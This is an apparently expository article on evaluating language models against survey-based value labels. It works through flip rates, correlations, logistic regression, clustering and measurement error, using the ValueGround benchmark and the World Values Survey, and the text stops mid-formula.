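# Do Language Models Depart from Survey-Based Labels Mostly Where Human Opinion Is Nearly Split?

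## Survey-based labels, divided opinion and changed answers

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. For questions about arithmetic or geography, the key comes from facts. Nobody can look up the answer to a question about values, such as whether having children is a duty towards society, so some researchers take the key from an opinion survey. They treat whichever of two options a population leans towards as the right answer, called a survey-based label, and a model earns a point by choosing it.

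*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that used standardized surveys to examine the values of language models. Five scored the models by accuracy, which requires a correct option for every question. Most of the others that compared models with people measured a distance between the two sets of answers.

On some survey questions the public divides almost evenly (near-split items), so the label is close to arbitrary. If models mostly miss labels on these items, their low scores may reflect human division more than model error. Divided opinion might also explain why a model changes its answer when a question is presented in a different form. Wang, Leiter and colleagues (2026) checked whether it could account for the changes they saw in *ValueGround*, a benchmark that presents survey options first in words and then as pictures.

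### From a thousand answers to one

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 adults whether shops should close on Sundays, and 510 say yes and 490 say no. The vote share for "yes", the fraction of people who chose it, is 51%, so the answer key lists "yes" as correct. The pollster then asks whether shops should refund customers for spoiled food. 
Of the same 1,000 adults, 950 say yes, so the key again lists "yes". A model that answers "no" to both questions loses one point on each, although 490 of the people surveyed agree with its first answer and only 50 agree with its second.

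The answer key omits the size of each majority, so readers can't tell how firm a label is. In a sample of 1,000 people, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the true share in favour of Sunday closing is 51%, roughly one such sample in four would show a majority for "no". No realistic amount of resampling would reverse the refund label. Without the percentages, readers also can't tell what a good score would be. A randomly chosen citizen matches the Sunday label 51% of the time and the refund label 95% of the time, so a model with 51% accuracy on questions as divided as Sunday closing does as well as an ordinary member of the public.

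The same problem arises in speech emotion recognition, where several listeners may judge each recording. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that labelling a recording with a single winning emotion can make a model look wrong even when it favours an emotion that just as many listeners chose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels collapse intermediate and mixed positions in the survey, and they warn against reading the labels as a full account of any country's values.

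Their labels come from the World Values Survey, an international research programme that Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan and his team started in 1981. National teams question representative samples of adults about every five years, mostly face to face. For the seventh wave, the organisers set a minimum effective sample of 1,000 people in small countries, 1,200 in countries with more than two million inhabitants and 1,500 in large, diverse countries such as China. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories for that wave. It also dates the American fieldwork to the spring of 2017, so a two-point lead recorded then may no longer hold. The World Values Survey says an eighth wave began in January 2024.

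### Wrong answers, changed answers and wavering

Three different observations can make a model look unreliable on such questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Label disagreement occurs when a model's answer differs from the label, for example when the model chooses "no" and the label is "yes". A flip occurs when the same model answers the same question differently under two conditions, regardless of the label. The researcher might reorder the options, reword the question or put unrelated text in front of it. ValueGround replaces the written options with images and calls a flip between the two formats a reversal. The model's own split is how its answers divide when the same request is repeated. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so 50 identical requests may yield 35 answers of "yes" and 15 of "no".

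*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) asks a model each multiple-choice question once for every rotation of its options and records a flip when the content of the chosen option changes. A model that always replies "A" therefore flips on every question, because each rotation puts a different option at A.

A model can flip many of its answers without any change in accuracy. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 two-option questions right with written options and 70 right with images. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the model flipped on 30 questions. With two options, every flip either gains or loses a point, so the change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses, while the flip rate is their sum. Two scores of 70% are therefore compatible with anywhere from 0 to 60 flips.

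A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed models by storing their numbers less precisely. Accuracy on seven standard tests stayed within about 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed 10,000 tokens of invented words before exam questions. Grok 4.20's accuracy on the test MMLU-Pro changed by 0.1 percentage points, but on the worst-hit tenth of the questions, its chance of a correct answer fell by an average of 21 percentage points.

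Conversely, a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On the Sunday question, it might choose "no" in words, in pictures and in every order of the options. Ok and colleagues call such questions stable-wrong. They also found that a popular remedy for order effects, combining a model's answers under an ordering and its reverse, lowers the flip rate partly by making some questions stable-wrong. A low flip rate is therefore not evidence that a model agrees with the public.

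A model's own split also matters in practice because many studies record only one answer. Libovický compared taking the model's most probable wording with drawing many random samples. For one Mistral model that reasoned before answering, the mean squared difference from American survey averages was 0.188 using the most probable wording and 0.022 using random samples. The gap between American and British respondents is 0.009. The choice of method alone could make that model look either far from American opinion or fairly close to it.

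### Why a divided public might mean more flips

Imagine a model that answers like a citizen drawn at random, with a fresh draw each time. If a fraction *p* of the public says yes, the model says yes with probability *p*. Two independent answers differ when the first is yes and the second no, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or when the first is no and the second yes, with the same probability. Adding them gives

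P(flip) = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5, the model changes its answer half the time. It disagrees with the label whenever it draws the minority answer, which happens with probability 1 − *p* when "yes" is the majority answer.

| Vote share of the leading side | Chance of label disagreement | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% |
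| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% |

In the flip column, the rate falls by only two percentage points between an even split and 60%, but by fourteen between 80% and 90%. Even a model that copied the public perfectly would therefore flip almost as often on moderately divided questions as on near-split ones. A study would need many lopsided questions to detect a link between divided opinion and flipping.

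The formula also works with a model's share of "yes" answers in place of the public's. A model that says yes 80% of the time will give different answers in 32% of pairs of identical requests. Some of the answers that change between two conditions may therefore have changed anyway. Zhang and colleagues estimate this background rate from repeated answers without the added text and subtract it.

### Why it might not

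All this assumes that the model answers each call as a different citizen would, but Wang and colleagues instruct models to choose the option that better matches a country's typical value orientation. A model that can identify the majority view should therefore choose it every time, whether 51% or 95% of the public holds it. Its answers would then never change and would always match the label, however divided the public was.

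Models do seem inclined to answer this way. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. It switched to B when they swapped the percentages, so the instruction did affect its answers. It also gave the 70/30 split correctly when asked to describe the distribution instead of sampling from it. They then had it play people with stated demographic traits and answer opinion-poll questions, 50 times for each pairing of person and question. In 57% of the pairings, all 50 answers were the same. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind current models, but five other model families showed a similar tendency when asked for random numbers.

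Related work on simulated respondents has found similar results. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of shopping decisions, found that models identify which offers people prefer but miss much of the variation in human answers.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured how much of the variation in answers is explained by group membership. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

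Still, a model has to identify which side leads, and a two-point lead is hard to detect. Suppose its estimate of the vote share is typically off by five points, with a new error each time the presentation changes, and it always picks the side with the higher estimated share. If the errors are normally distributed, its answer would flip between presentations about 49% of the time at a true share of 51%, 27% at 55% and 4% at 60%. Flips would again be more common at narrow margins, but their rate would fall far more steeply than in the table. If the error stayed the same across presentations, the model would still miss labels on near-split items, but its answers would never flip.

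A second difficulty is that a population that splits 51 to 49 may contain nobody who is undecided. If a survey asked the same 1,000 adults the Sunday question again, this time with pictures, they might all repeat their first answers. The expression 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the chance that two citizens drawn at random disagree. It does not measure how often one citizen would change their answer, which is the closer analogue of a flip.

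Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) show in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* that the same average rating can come from broad agreement that an emotion is moderate, or from a split between readers who see none and readers who see a strong one. Some of the apparent disagreement came from incomplete labelling. One of the three annotators had labelled only 184 of 1,677 passages, and on those passages alone, agreement with the other two was roughly five times as high. The study concerns emotion in text, and its authors do not claim to have found the causes of any particular disagreement. But a survey's vote share is also an incomplete summary, since it records how many people took each side and omits how firmly they held it or how they understood the question.

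### Three explanations to test

The simplest explanation for a model's disagreement with a survey-based label is that the label is arbitrary. When the public is nearly tied, the answer key must still name a winner, and the model may happen to choose the other answer. If so, disagreement should be common on near-split items and rare where 90% of people agree. This explains flips less well, because whether a model changes its answer doesn't depend on the label. Human division can produce flips only if it affects the model somehow, perhaps through training text that argues both sides or through the shaky estimates described above. If the labels are arbitrary, flips that gain a point and flips that lose one should roughly balance on near-split items.

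Another possibility is that some questions are hard for both people and models. A vague question may both divide the public and make a model's answers unstable because it can be read in more than one way. Narrow margins would then accompany flips without causing them. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) offers partial support. Gemini 3 reasoned longer, on average, about items on which people disagreed more, and its ratings differed most from human ratings in the middle of the likelihood scale, where people also agreed less. But its answers varied less than the human answers on every item, so any difficulty it had did not produce human-like variation.

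The remaining explanation is a model failure unrelated to human division, such as misreading an image, favouring the letter A or being distracted by irrelevant text. Answers should then flip at about the same rate whether 51% or 95% of people agree. ValueGround's May 2026 revision came close to this, with a reversal rate of 33.3% in the fifth of items with the narrowest margins and 30.1% in the fifth with the widest. The invented-word experiments also fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues had three models flag ambiguous questions and found no correlation between ambiguity and how much a model's performance changed. The questions most affected in one model also overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict with those most affected in another, which is hard to explain if the cause lies in the question. However, these were exam questions with factual answers, and models, not people,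 judged their ambiguity.

More than one of these explanations can hold within a single benchmark. Arbitrary labels and difficulty shared by people and models are especially hard to tell apart, since both would make models depart from the label more often where the human margin is narrow. Separating them requires another measurement, such as the model's own split on the same items or a second group of people's answers to the same questions.

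## Testing the link with correlations, logistic models and binned rates

To choose between these explanations, a researcher first has to measure how much more often answers flip when the human margin is narrow. Wang and colleagues did this for ValueGround, in which six models answered 2,865 country–question pairs drawn from 224 questions and 13 countries. They used correlation coefficients, a logistic regression and a table of binned rates. These methods can make the same trend in the same answers look negligible or overwhelming. The reasons are easiest to see in data small enough to check by hand.

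Suppose a model answers 500 two-option survey questions twice, once in words and once in pictures. A question's margin is the distance between its vote share and 50%, so a 55–45 split has a margin of 0.05.

| Margin | Vote share of the leading side | Questions | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 100 | 30 |
| 0.15 | 65% | 100 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 100 | 24 |
| 0.35 | 85% | 100 | 21 |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100 | 18 |

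The model flips on 120 of the 500 questions (24%), and its flip rate drops by three percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the margin.

### One trend, two correlations

Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear trend) to +1 (a perfect rising line). To use it here, score each flip as 1 and each unchanged answer as 0. Then

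*r* = covariance of margin and score / (standard deviation of margin × standard deviation of score).

The covariance is the average product of the two deviations from their means. Questions with a margin of 0.05 lie 0.20 below the mean margin, and their flip rate lies 0.06 above the mean rate, so their product is −0.012. Averaging over all five groups gives −0.006. The standard deviation is 0.141 for the margins and √(0.24 × 0.76) = 0.427 for the scores, so

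*r* = −0.006 / (0.141 × 0.427) ≈ −0.10.

The square of *r* is about 0.01, which means that a straight line in the margin accounts for 1% of the variance in flips.

Correlating the five group rates with the five margins instead gives *r* = −1, because the points lie exactly on a line. The trend is no steeper than before, and the covariance is still −0.006. Only the standard deviation of the outcome has changed, from 0.427 to 0.042, because a single question must score 0 or 1 while the group rates range only from 0.18 to 0.30. Averaging removed the differences between questions with the same margin, which made up 99% of the variance.

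Statisticians call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation, and using it to draw conclusions about individual cases is a fallacy. Here, even someone who knew every margin would do best to predict "no flip" for all 500 questions, because no group's flip rate reaches 50%. They would be wrong on 120 questions, the same number as someone who knew none of the margins.

Partial averaging also strengthens the correlation, but by less. If six models had these flip rates and flipped independently at any given margin, averaging their scores for each question would move the correlation from −0.10 to −0.24. In ValueGround, the same step moved it from −0.108 to −0.220. Correlations from two studies are therefore comparable only if both averaged over similar numbers of answers.

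A correlation of −0.10 doesn't show that human division is unimportant, either. For the model that answers like a random citizen, the chance of a flip depends only on the vote share, yet its item-level correlation across these five margins would be only −0.30. The coefficient stays far from −1 because each outcome is either 0 or 1 and is partly determined by chance.

Spearman's rank correlation applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the values. It measures how consistently one quantity falls as the other rises, whether along a straight line or a curve. If the five groups had 40, 22, 20, 19 and 18 flips, Spearman's coefficient for the group rates would still be −1, while Pearson's would be −0.81. Ranking matters much less for single questions, because the outcome has only two values. In the invented data, both coefficients for single questions are −0.10.

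### From odds to probabilities

A straight line through flip rates can predict impossible values, such as a rate below zero. Logistic regression avoids this by working with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 30% chance of a flip means odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The model is

log[P(flip) / (1 − P(flip))] = *a* + *b* × margin,

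where *a* is the log odds of a flip when the public is exactly tied and *b* is the change in log odds per unit of margin. For the invented data, the best fit has *a* ≈ −0.75 and *b* ≈ −1.66.

Margins stop at 0.5, so researchers usually state the effect for a step smaller than a full unit. Each additional 0.1 of margin multiplies the odds of a flip by *e* raised to the power −0.166, or about 0.85. Wang and colleagues estimate a slightly steeper effect for ValueGround, with an odds ratio of 0.812.

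An odds ratio of 0.85 means that each step up in margin cuts the odds of a flip by 15%, which is easy to misread as a 15% cut in the flip rate. At a margin of 0.05, the odds are 0.43, which is a flip rate of 30%. One step lowers the odds to about 0.36. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, so the flip rate is now 0.36/1.36, or about 27%, a relative fall of about a tenth. After four steps, the odds are 0.43 × 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.22, and the flip rate is 18%. The percentage cuts in the odds and in the flip rate are nearly equal only when flips are rare.

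### A separate baseline for each model

Most studies pool several models, and pooling can create a trend that no single model has. Imagine one model that flips on 10% of questions at every margin and another that flips on 40% at every margin. If the first mostly answered lopsided questions and the second mostly near-split ones, flips would appear to decline with margin in the combined data. Model fixed effects prevent this by giving each model its own baseline:

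log odds of a flip = *a*(model) + *b* × margin.

The slope *b* then comes from comparing flip rates at narrow and wide margins within each model. The baselines account for anything that raises or lowers a model's flip rate at all margins, such as its size or a poor ability to interpret images.

In ValueGround, every model answered the same questions about the same countries, so the design had already ruled out that kind of false trend. Adding the baselines moved the odds ratio from 0.812 to 0.804. A shift of this size is unsurprising, because odds ratios tend to move further from 1 when a logistic regression includes another strong predictor, even one unrelated to the margin.

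Every model sees the same questions, so a separate baseline for each model cannot account for differences between questions. Near-split questions might more often concern abstract duties that are hard to draw, or their wording might be vaguer. A separate baseline for each question would account for such differences, because the regression would then compare the same question across countries. For example, if Germans divide evenly on a question and Nigerians almost all agree, the regression would test whether the model flips more often when asked about Germany. The topic, wording and pictures are identical, so they could not explain a difference by themselves. The comparison would still need country baselines, since a model may know more about Germany.

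### What binned rates reveal

Correlations and odds ratios reduce a trend to one number. To see the trend's shape, a researcher can sort the questions by margin, split them into groups of equal size, called equal-frequency bins, and compute the flip rate in each. Because the bins are the same size, their rates have similar precision. The table compares the original invented model with two others that also flip on 120 of the 500 questions.

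| Margin | Steady decline | Peak at near-split questions | Drop at lopsided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 | 36 | 27 |
| 0.15 | 27 | 21 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 21 | 27 |
| 0.35 | 21 | 21 | 27 |
| 0.45 | 18 | 21 | 12 |

All three models have an item-level correlation of −0.10 and an odds ratio of 0.85. Their logistic fits are identical because the fit depends only on the total number of flips and the sum of the margins at which they occur. But dropping the near-split questions would remove the whole trend for the second model and none of it for the third.

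The shape of the binned rates also helps distinguish a model that answers like a random citizen from one that misjudges questions where opinion is nearly split, since only the second model's flip rate peaks sharply there. The bins also show how often a model flips, which a correlation omits. For example, the original model still flips on 18% of questions where 95% of people agree.

Binned rates can also mislead. Merging the first two groups of the second model gives a rate of 28.5%, which turns its sharp peak into a gentle slope. With very small bins, a bump may be noise, because a flip rate of 24% among 100 questions has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, larger than the three-point steps in the original data. Bins with equal numbers of questions can also cover unequal ranges of margin, as in ValueGround, where the first bin spans 0.061 and the last spans 0.193.

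The most serious risk is choosing the bin boundaries after seeing the results. For the second model, a cut at 0.1 gives flip rates of 36% and 21% on its two sides, while a cut at 0.4 gives 25% and 21%. Fixing the boundaries in advance or reporting several sets reduces this concern.

### Many answers to one question

If the 500 invented answers are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.73 to 0.98. Answers in real benchmarks are rarely independent. A confusing picture may mislead several models about several countries each, so one question can produce dozens of flips. Treating those flips as separate evidence makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

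Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, defines it as the variance under the actual sampling scheme divided by the variance under simple random sampling. For clusters of *m* answers each, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if answers to the same question resemble each other no more than answers to different questions do, and 1 if all answers to the same question are identical. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

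Suppose the 500 invented answers came from five models answering the same 100 questions, with ρ = 0.25. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the 500 answers carry as much information as 250 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of 1.41, and the interval for the odds ratio widens to between 0.69 and 1.04, which includes 1, the value that would mean no link.

ρ varies widely across recent evaluations. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, ρ was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers held only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. With ρ near 0.9, its design effect is about 40, which widens a margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*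 (2026) found that clustering barely changed the standard errors in human comparisons of chatbots, where prompts hardly ever recur.

The case closest to survey-based labels is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a cross-cultural audit with a ρ of 0.27 for prompts and 0.19 for countries. The paper describes its uncorrected significance test as conservative. The opposite seems true, because when answers within a cluster resemble each other, an uncorrected test of the average is too likely to show a difference.

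Adding more models or repeated answers helps only up to a point, because the effective sample size from one question cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Answers from different models are probably less correlated. Averaging six independent models would have multiplied ValueGround's correlation by about 2.4. The actual factor was 2.0, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.1 among models answering the same question about the same country.

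The simple formula applies in full to the slope only if all answers in a cluster share one margin. When a question covers many countries, its margins differ, and a better approximation multiplies ρ for flips by the corresponding ρ for margins. Suppose six models answer a question about 13 countries, giving 78 answers, and ρ is 0.05 for flips and 0.5 for margins. The design effect is then 1 + 77 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.9, compared with 4.9 from the simple formula. Sharing questions helps comparisons between models, as *Who Gets Named* points out, because each model gets the same easy and hard prompts.

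### Error bars that allow for clustering

Clustered standard errors estimate the extra variance directly from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for an average score:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where *n* is the number of answers, *s̄* is their average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers in the same cluster. If answers to one question tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. For a regression slope, the same calculation uses the errors of the fitted model, weighted by how far each margin lies from the mean.

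Clustering can make the standard error much larger. On MGSM, a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 percentage points with clustering and 0.86 without. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

A cluster bootstrap reaches a similar result by repeatedly drawing whole questions, with all their answers, and recalculating the estimate each time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that does this for evaluation results. The method needs many clusters, though. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on a programming benchmark whose tasks come from different code repositories. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time with eight repositories and 53% with two.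 ValueGround's 224 questions should be enough for resampling by question, but its 13 countries and six models are few for resampling by country or model.

Wang and colleagues give no standard errors for their correlations or odds ratios, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the link they found. With 17,190 answers, the pooled correlation would be more than four standard errors from zero even with a design effect of 10.

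Mixed-effects models build the clustering into the regression:

log odds of a flip = *a*(model) + *b* × margin + *u*(question) + *v*(country).

The terms *u* and *v* are random effects. The regression treats them as draws from bell curves centred on zero, estimates the width of each curve and pulls baselines with little data towards the average. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models across about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, uses random effects because hundreds of fixed terms would overfit. Random effects assume that question baselines are unrelated to the margin. If flip-prone questions also tend to be near-split, *b* will absorb part of the effect of their baselines, a problem that fixed question effects avoid.

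The choice of grouping variables matters as much as the choice of method. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 exam questions. With a random effect for subject alone, the standard error of a difference between models was 0.0157. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130, because the analysis then accounted for all the models having faced the same questions. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, differences between items accounted for 6.6% of the variance and differences between models for 2.6%. If flips follow a similar pattern, a regression with a baseline for each model but no term for each question misses the larger source of clustering.

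*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, also recommends considering mixed models. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes tests on 22 language models in which mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but required extra assumptions.

None of these methods identifies what makes a question prone to flipping. Qiu grouped mathematics problems by subject and difficulty, and the design-effect formula predicted the extra variance fairly well. But the problems had no common source, and the extra variance disappeared once every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. Similarly, a high ρ for questions in a values benchmark could come from poor pictures, vague wording or a divided public.

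### When the margin itself is uncertain

A survey only estimates the margin, and random error in those estimates makes the trend flatter. Random error in the flips scatters the points around the trend but doesn't change its expected slope.

Suppose someone shuffled the recorded margins of a third of the invented questions. Two-thirds of each group would still be correctly placed, and the other third would be a random mix with an average flip rate of 24%. The expected counts would be 28, 26, 24, 22 and 20 instead of 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18. The slope would fall from three percentage points per 0.1 of margin to two, and the odds ratio would move from 0.85 to about 0.90, even though the model's answers hadn't changed.

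More generally, if the recorded margin equals the true margin plus an independent error, then

expected slope = true slope × Var(true margin) / [Var(true margin) + Var(error)].

The fraction is the reliability of the margin, and statisticians call the shrinkage attenuation. In the invented data, the true margins have a variance of 0.02. An error with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01, so the reliability is two-thirds, as in the shuffled example. With only the sampling error of a 1,000-person poll, the reliability would be 0.99, so serious attenuation would have to come from other problems, such as opinions that have shifted since the survey.

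The formula is exact for a linear model and approximate for a logistic model. It fails close to a tie, where errors cannot push the margin below zero. It also assumes that errors in the margin are unrelated to flipping. If vague questions have both unreliable margins and frequent flips, the bias could go in either direction.

Question baselines can make attenuation worse because they remove the differences between questions, leaving only those between countries, while much of the error remains. If a quarter of the true variance is left, or 0.005, an error variance of 0.01 reduces the reliability to one-third. A link that weakens after a researcher adds question baselines might therefore have come from topic and wording, or it might be real but obscured by measurement error. Comparing the margins from two separate surveys of the same population would help to distinguish these explanations,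 because the agreement between the surveys can be used to estimate the reliability.

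## What distance from the midpoint of a survey scale measures

In the invented data above, a question's margin was the distance between its vote share and 50%. ValueGround's midpoint margin equals that distance only when a question has two options. Many World Values Survey questions have four, five or ten options, and on those a margin of zero can occur when people are split between the two extremes or when most of them answer near the middle.

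### From response codes to a label

The survey stores every answer as a number. For example, answers to the question about how much control people feel they have over their lives run from 1 to 10. Wang and colleagues turn a country's answers into a label and a margin in four steps.

1. They keep only the positive codes, since the survey uses negative ones for "don't know" and refusals, and calculate the average.
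2. They take the two options that the model will see, which are the first and last on the survey's list, and rescale the average so that the first option is 0 and the last is 1:

   *u* = (average code − first code) / (last code − first code).

3. The label is the nearer end, so the first option wins if *u* is below 0.5 and the last option wins if it is above. They drop exact ties.
4. The midpoint margin is |*u* − 0.5|.

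Suppose a survey asks how far people trust foreigners, and 10% answer "completely" (1), 40% "somewhat" (2), 30% "not very much" (3) and 20% "not at all" (4). The average is 2.6, so *u* = (2.6 − 1)/3 = 0.533. The label is "not at all" and the margin is 0.033. Half the respondents are on the trusting side, and only a fifth chose the answer that counts as correct. The model has to choose between "completely" and "not at all", although 70% of respondents chose neither.

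If a question has two options, coded 1 and 2, and a share *p* of respondents choose the second, the average is 1 × (1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 1 + *p*. Rescaling gives *u* = *p*, so the margin is |*p* − 0.5|. The more popular option's lead in share of respondents is twice the margin.

### Different publics with the same margin

On a longer scale, the margin also depends on how far people's answers lie from the middle:

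margin = |share above × average distance above − share below × average distance below|.

Both distances are from the midpoint of the rescaled 0–1 scale. With two options, every answer lies 0.5 from the midpoint, and the formula reduces to half the leading option's lead. With ten options, an answer of 10 lies 0.5 away, but answers of 5 and 6 lie only 0.056 away, so one person who answers 10 offsets nine who answer 5.

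The table applies the rule to five invented countries answering a ten-point question.

| Answers | Average | Label | Midpoint margin | Share answering 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 5, half 6 | 5.5 | Tie | 0 | 50% |
| Half 1, half 10 | 5.5 | Tie | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone 6 | 6.0 | Upper end | 0.056 | 100% |
| 60% answer 5, 40% answer 10 | 7.0 | Upper end | 0.167 | 40% |
| 20% answer 2, 80% answer 9 | 7.6 | Upper end | 0.233 | 80% |

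In one of the two tied countries, nobody is more than half a point from the average, while in the other, everyone is at an extreme. The country where everyone answers 6 is unanimous, but its margin would put it in the lowest of ValueGround's five bins, which ends at 0.061. A country where everyone answers 5 would have the same margin and the opposite label. That label is awkward because a ten-point scale has no middle number and some people probably choose 5 to mean "neutral".

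In the country where 60% of people answered 5 and 40% answered 10, the label is the upper end of the scale, although most people answered in the lower half. A model that read the prompt's "typical value orientation" as the view of most people would choose the lower end and be marked wrong. The margin of 0.167 falls in the third bin, so an analyst looking for near-split items would miss this one.

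Even if just under 90% of people answer 5 and the rest answer 10, the average exceeds 5.5. On a ten-point scale, the average can fall on the opposite side of the midpoint from the majority at any margin below 0.222, a range that covers ValueGround's three lowest bins and the start of the fourth. Real answers are rarely arranged so neatly, and the average and the majority probably fall on the same side for most questions. They are most likely to fall on opposite sides when a minority has strong views and most people have mild ones.

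A more common problem is that longer scales produce smaller margins. If the public splits 70–30 on a two-option question, the margin is 0.20. With the same split on a ten-point question, the margin is 0.10 if people on both sides answer, on average, a quarter of the scale away from the midpoint. The low-margin bins may therefore hold more long-scale questions than the high-margin bins. Anything else about those questions that makes models flip would then look like an effect of divided opinion. Comparing only questions with the same number of options would remove this problem.

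### How often a sample picks the wrong side

A label can also be wrong because the survey happened to reach too many people from the smaller side. For a two-option question, the standard error of an option's share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the option's true support and *n* is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and true support of 52%, it is 1.58 percentage points. The label reverses if the sample underestimates that support by more than two points, or 1.27 standard errors, which has a probability of about 10% under a normal distribution.

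| True support | Chance of a reversed label, 1,000 independent respondents | Same, with a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 26% | 33% |
| 52% | 10% | 19% |
| 53% | 2.9% | 9% |
| 54% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 55% | 0.07% | 1.2% |

The last column allows for respondents who resemble each other, as neighbours often do. Its design effect of 2 is an illustration, since the true value varies by country and question. World Values Survey samples are not simple random draws. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*, for instance, describes two-stage stratified sampling with a target of 1,200 adults. The World Values Survey told national teams in its fifth wave to use as many primary sampling units as possible, which limits the sampling error that clustering adds. Some samples are also larger. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave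 7 in Russia* gives a target of 1,800, which would cut the chance of reversal at 52% support from 10% to about 4.5% if respondents were independent.

Sampling error alone therefore makes a label unreliable only in a narrow band around an even split. With 1,000 respondents, the risk that the label is reversed falls below 5% once true support passes 52.6% if responses are independent, or 53.7% if the design effect is 2. Both thresholds are well below 56.1%, the top of ValueGround's lowest bin for two-option questions.

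The lowest bin holds 573 of the 2,865 country–question pairs. By a rough calculation, sampling error would have reversed about 60 labels, or 2% of the total, if the true margins in that bin are evenly spread and every question has two options and 1,000 independent respondents. A design effect of 2 raises this to about 84, or 3%. The models missed 27% of the labels on average even with written options, so reversed labels could account for only a small part of their errors.

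Longer scales probably reduce the chance of reversal further. If answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, or 0.3 after rescaling, the standard error of *u* is 0.0095 with 1,000 respondents. At a margin of 0.02, the chance of reversal is then about 2%, compared with 10% on a two-option question.

### People who change their own answers

The same respondent may also answer differently on another occasion, which adds to the error from the choice of respondents. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with several similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin both times.

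Most of these questions came from conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between two hypothetical candidates, each described by randomly assigned attributes. These choices are harder than ordinary opinion questions. In a comparison of 11 questions, almost nobody changed their stated gender, while 53% changed their position on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation, where moving one point counts as a change. About half of the people who spent two seconds on a conjoint question changed their answer, but the rate levelled off at 22% among those who took ten seconds or more.

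Poor wording seems to explain little of this instability. When Jenke and King compared four older election-survey questions with improved versions, none of the differences in instability was statistically significant. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people decide. In eight experiments, they told respondents how likely each of two candidates was to be the better one for them, usually three in four for the favourite. About half still divided their votes between the two. They also surveyed 1,500 respondents simulated by Anthropic's Claude, and the simulated answers changed far less often than those of real people.

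Jenke and King describe a respondent who answers "yes" with probability *p* each time. That person's two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), the same expression that gave the flip rate of a model answering like a random citizen. Here, though, *p* belongs to one person. Averaging over a whole population gives

average chance of a change = 2*P*(1 − *P*) − 2 × Var(*p*),

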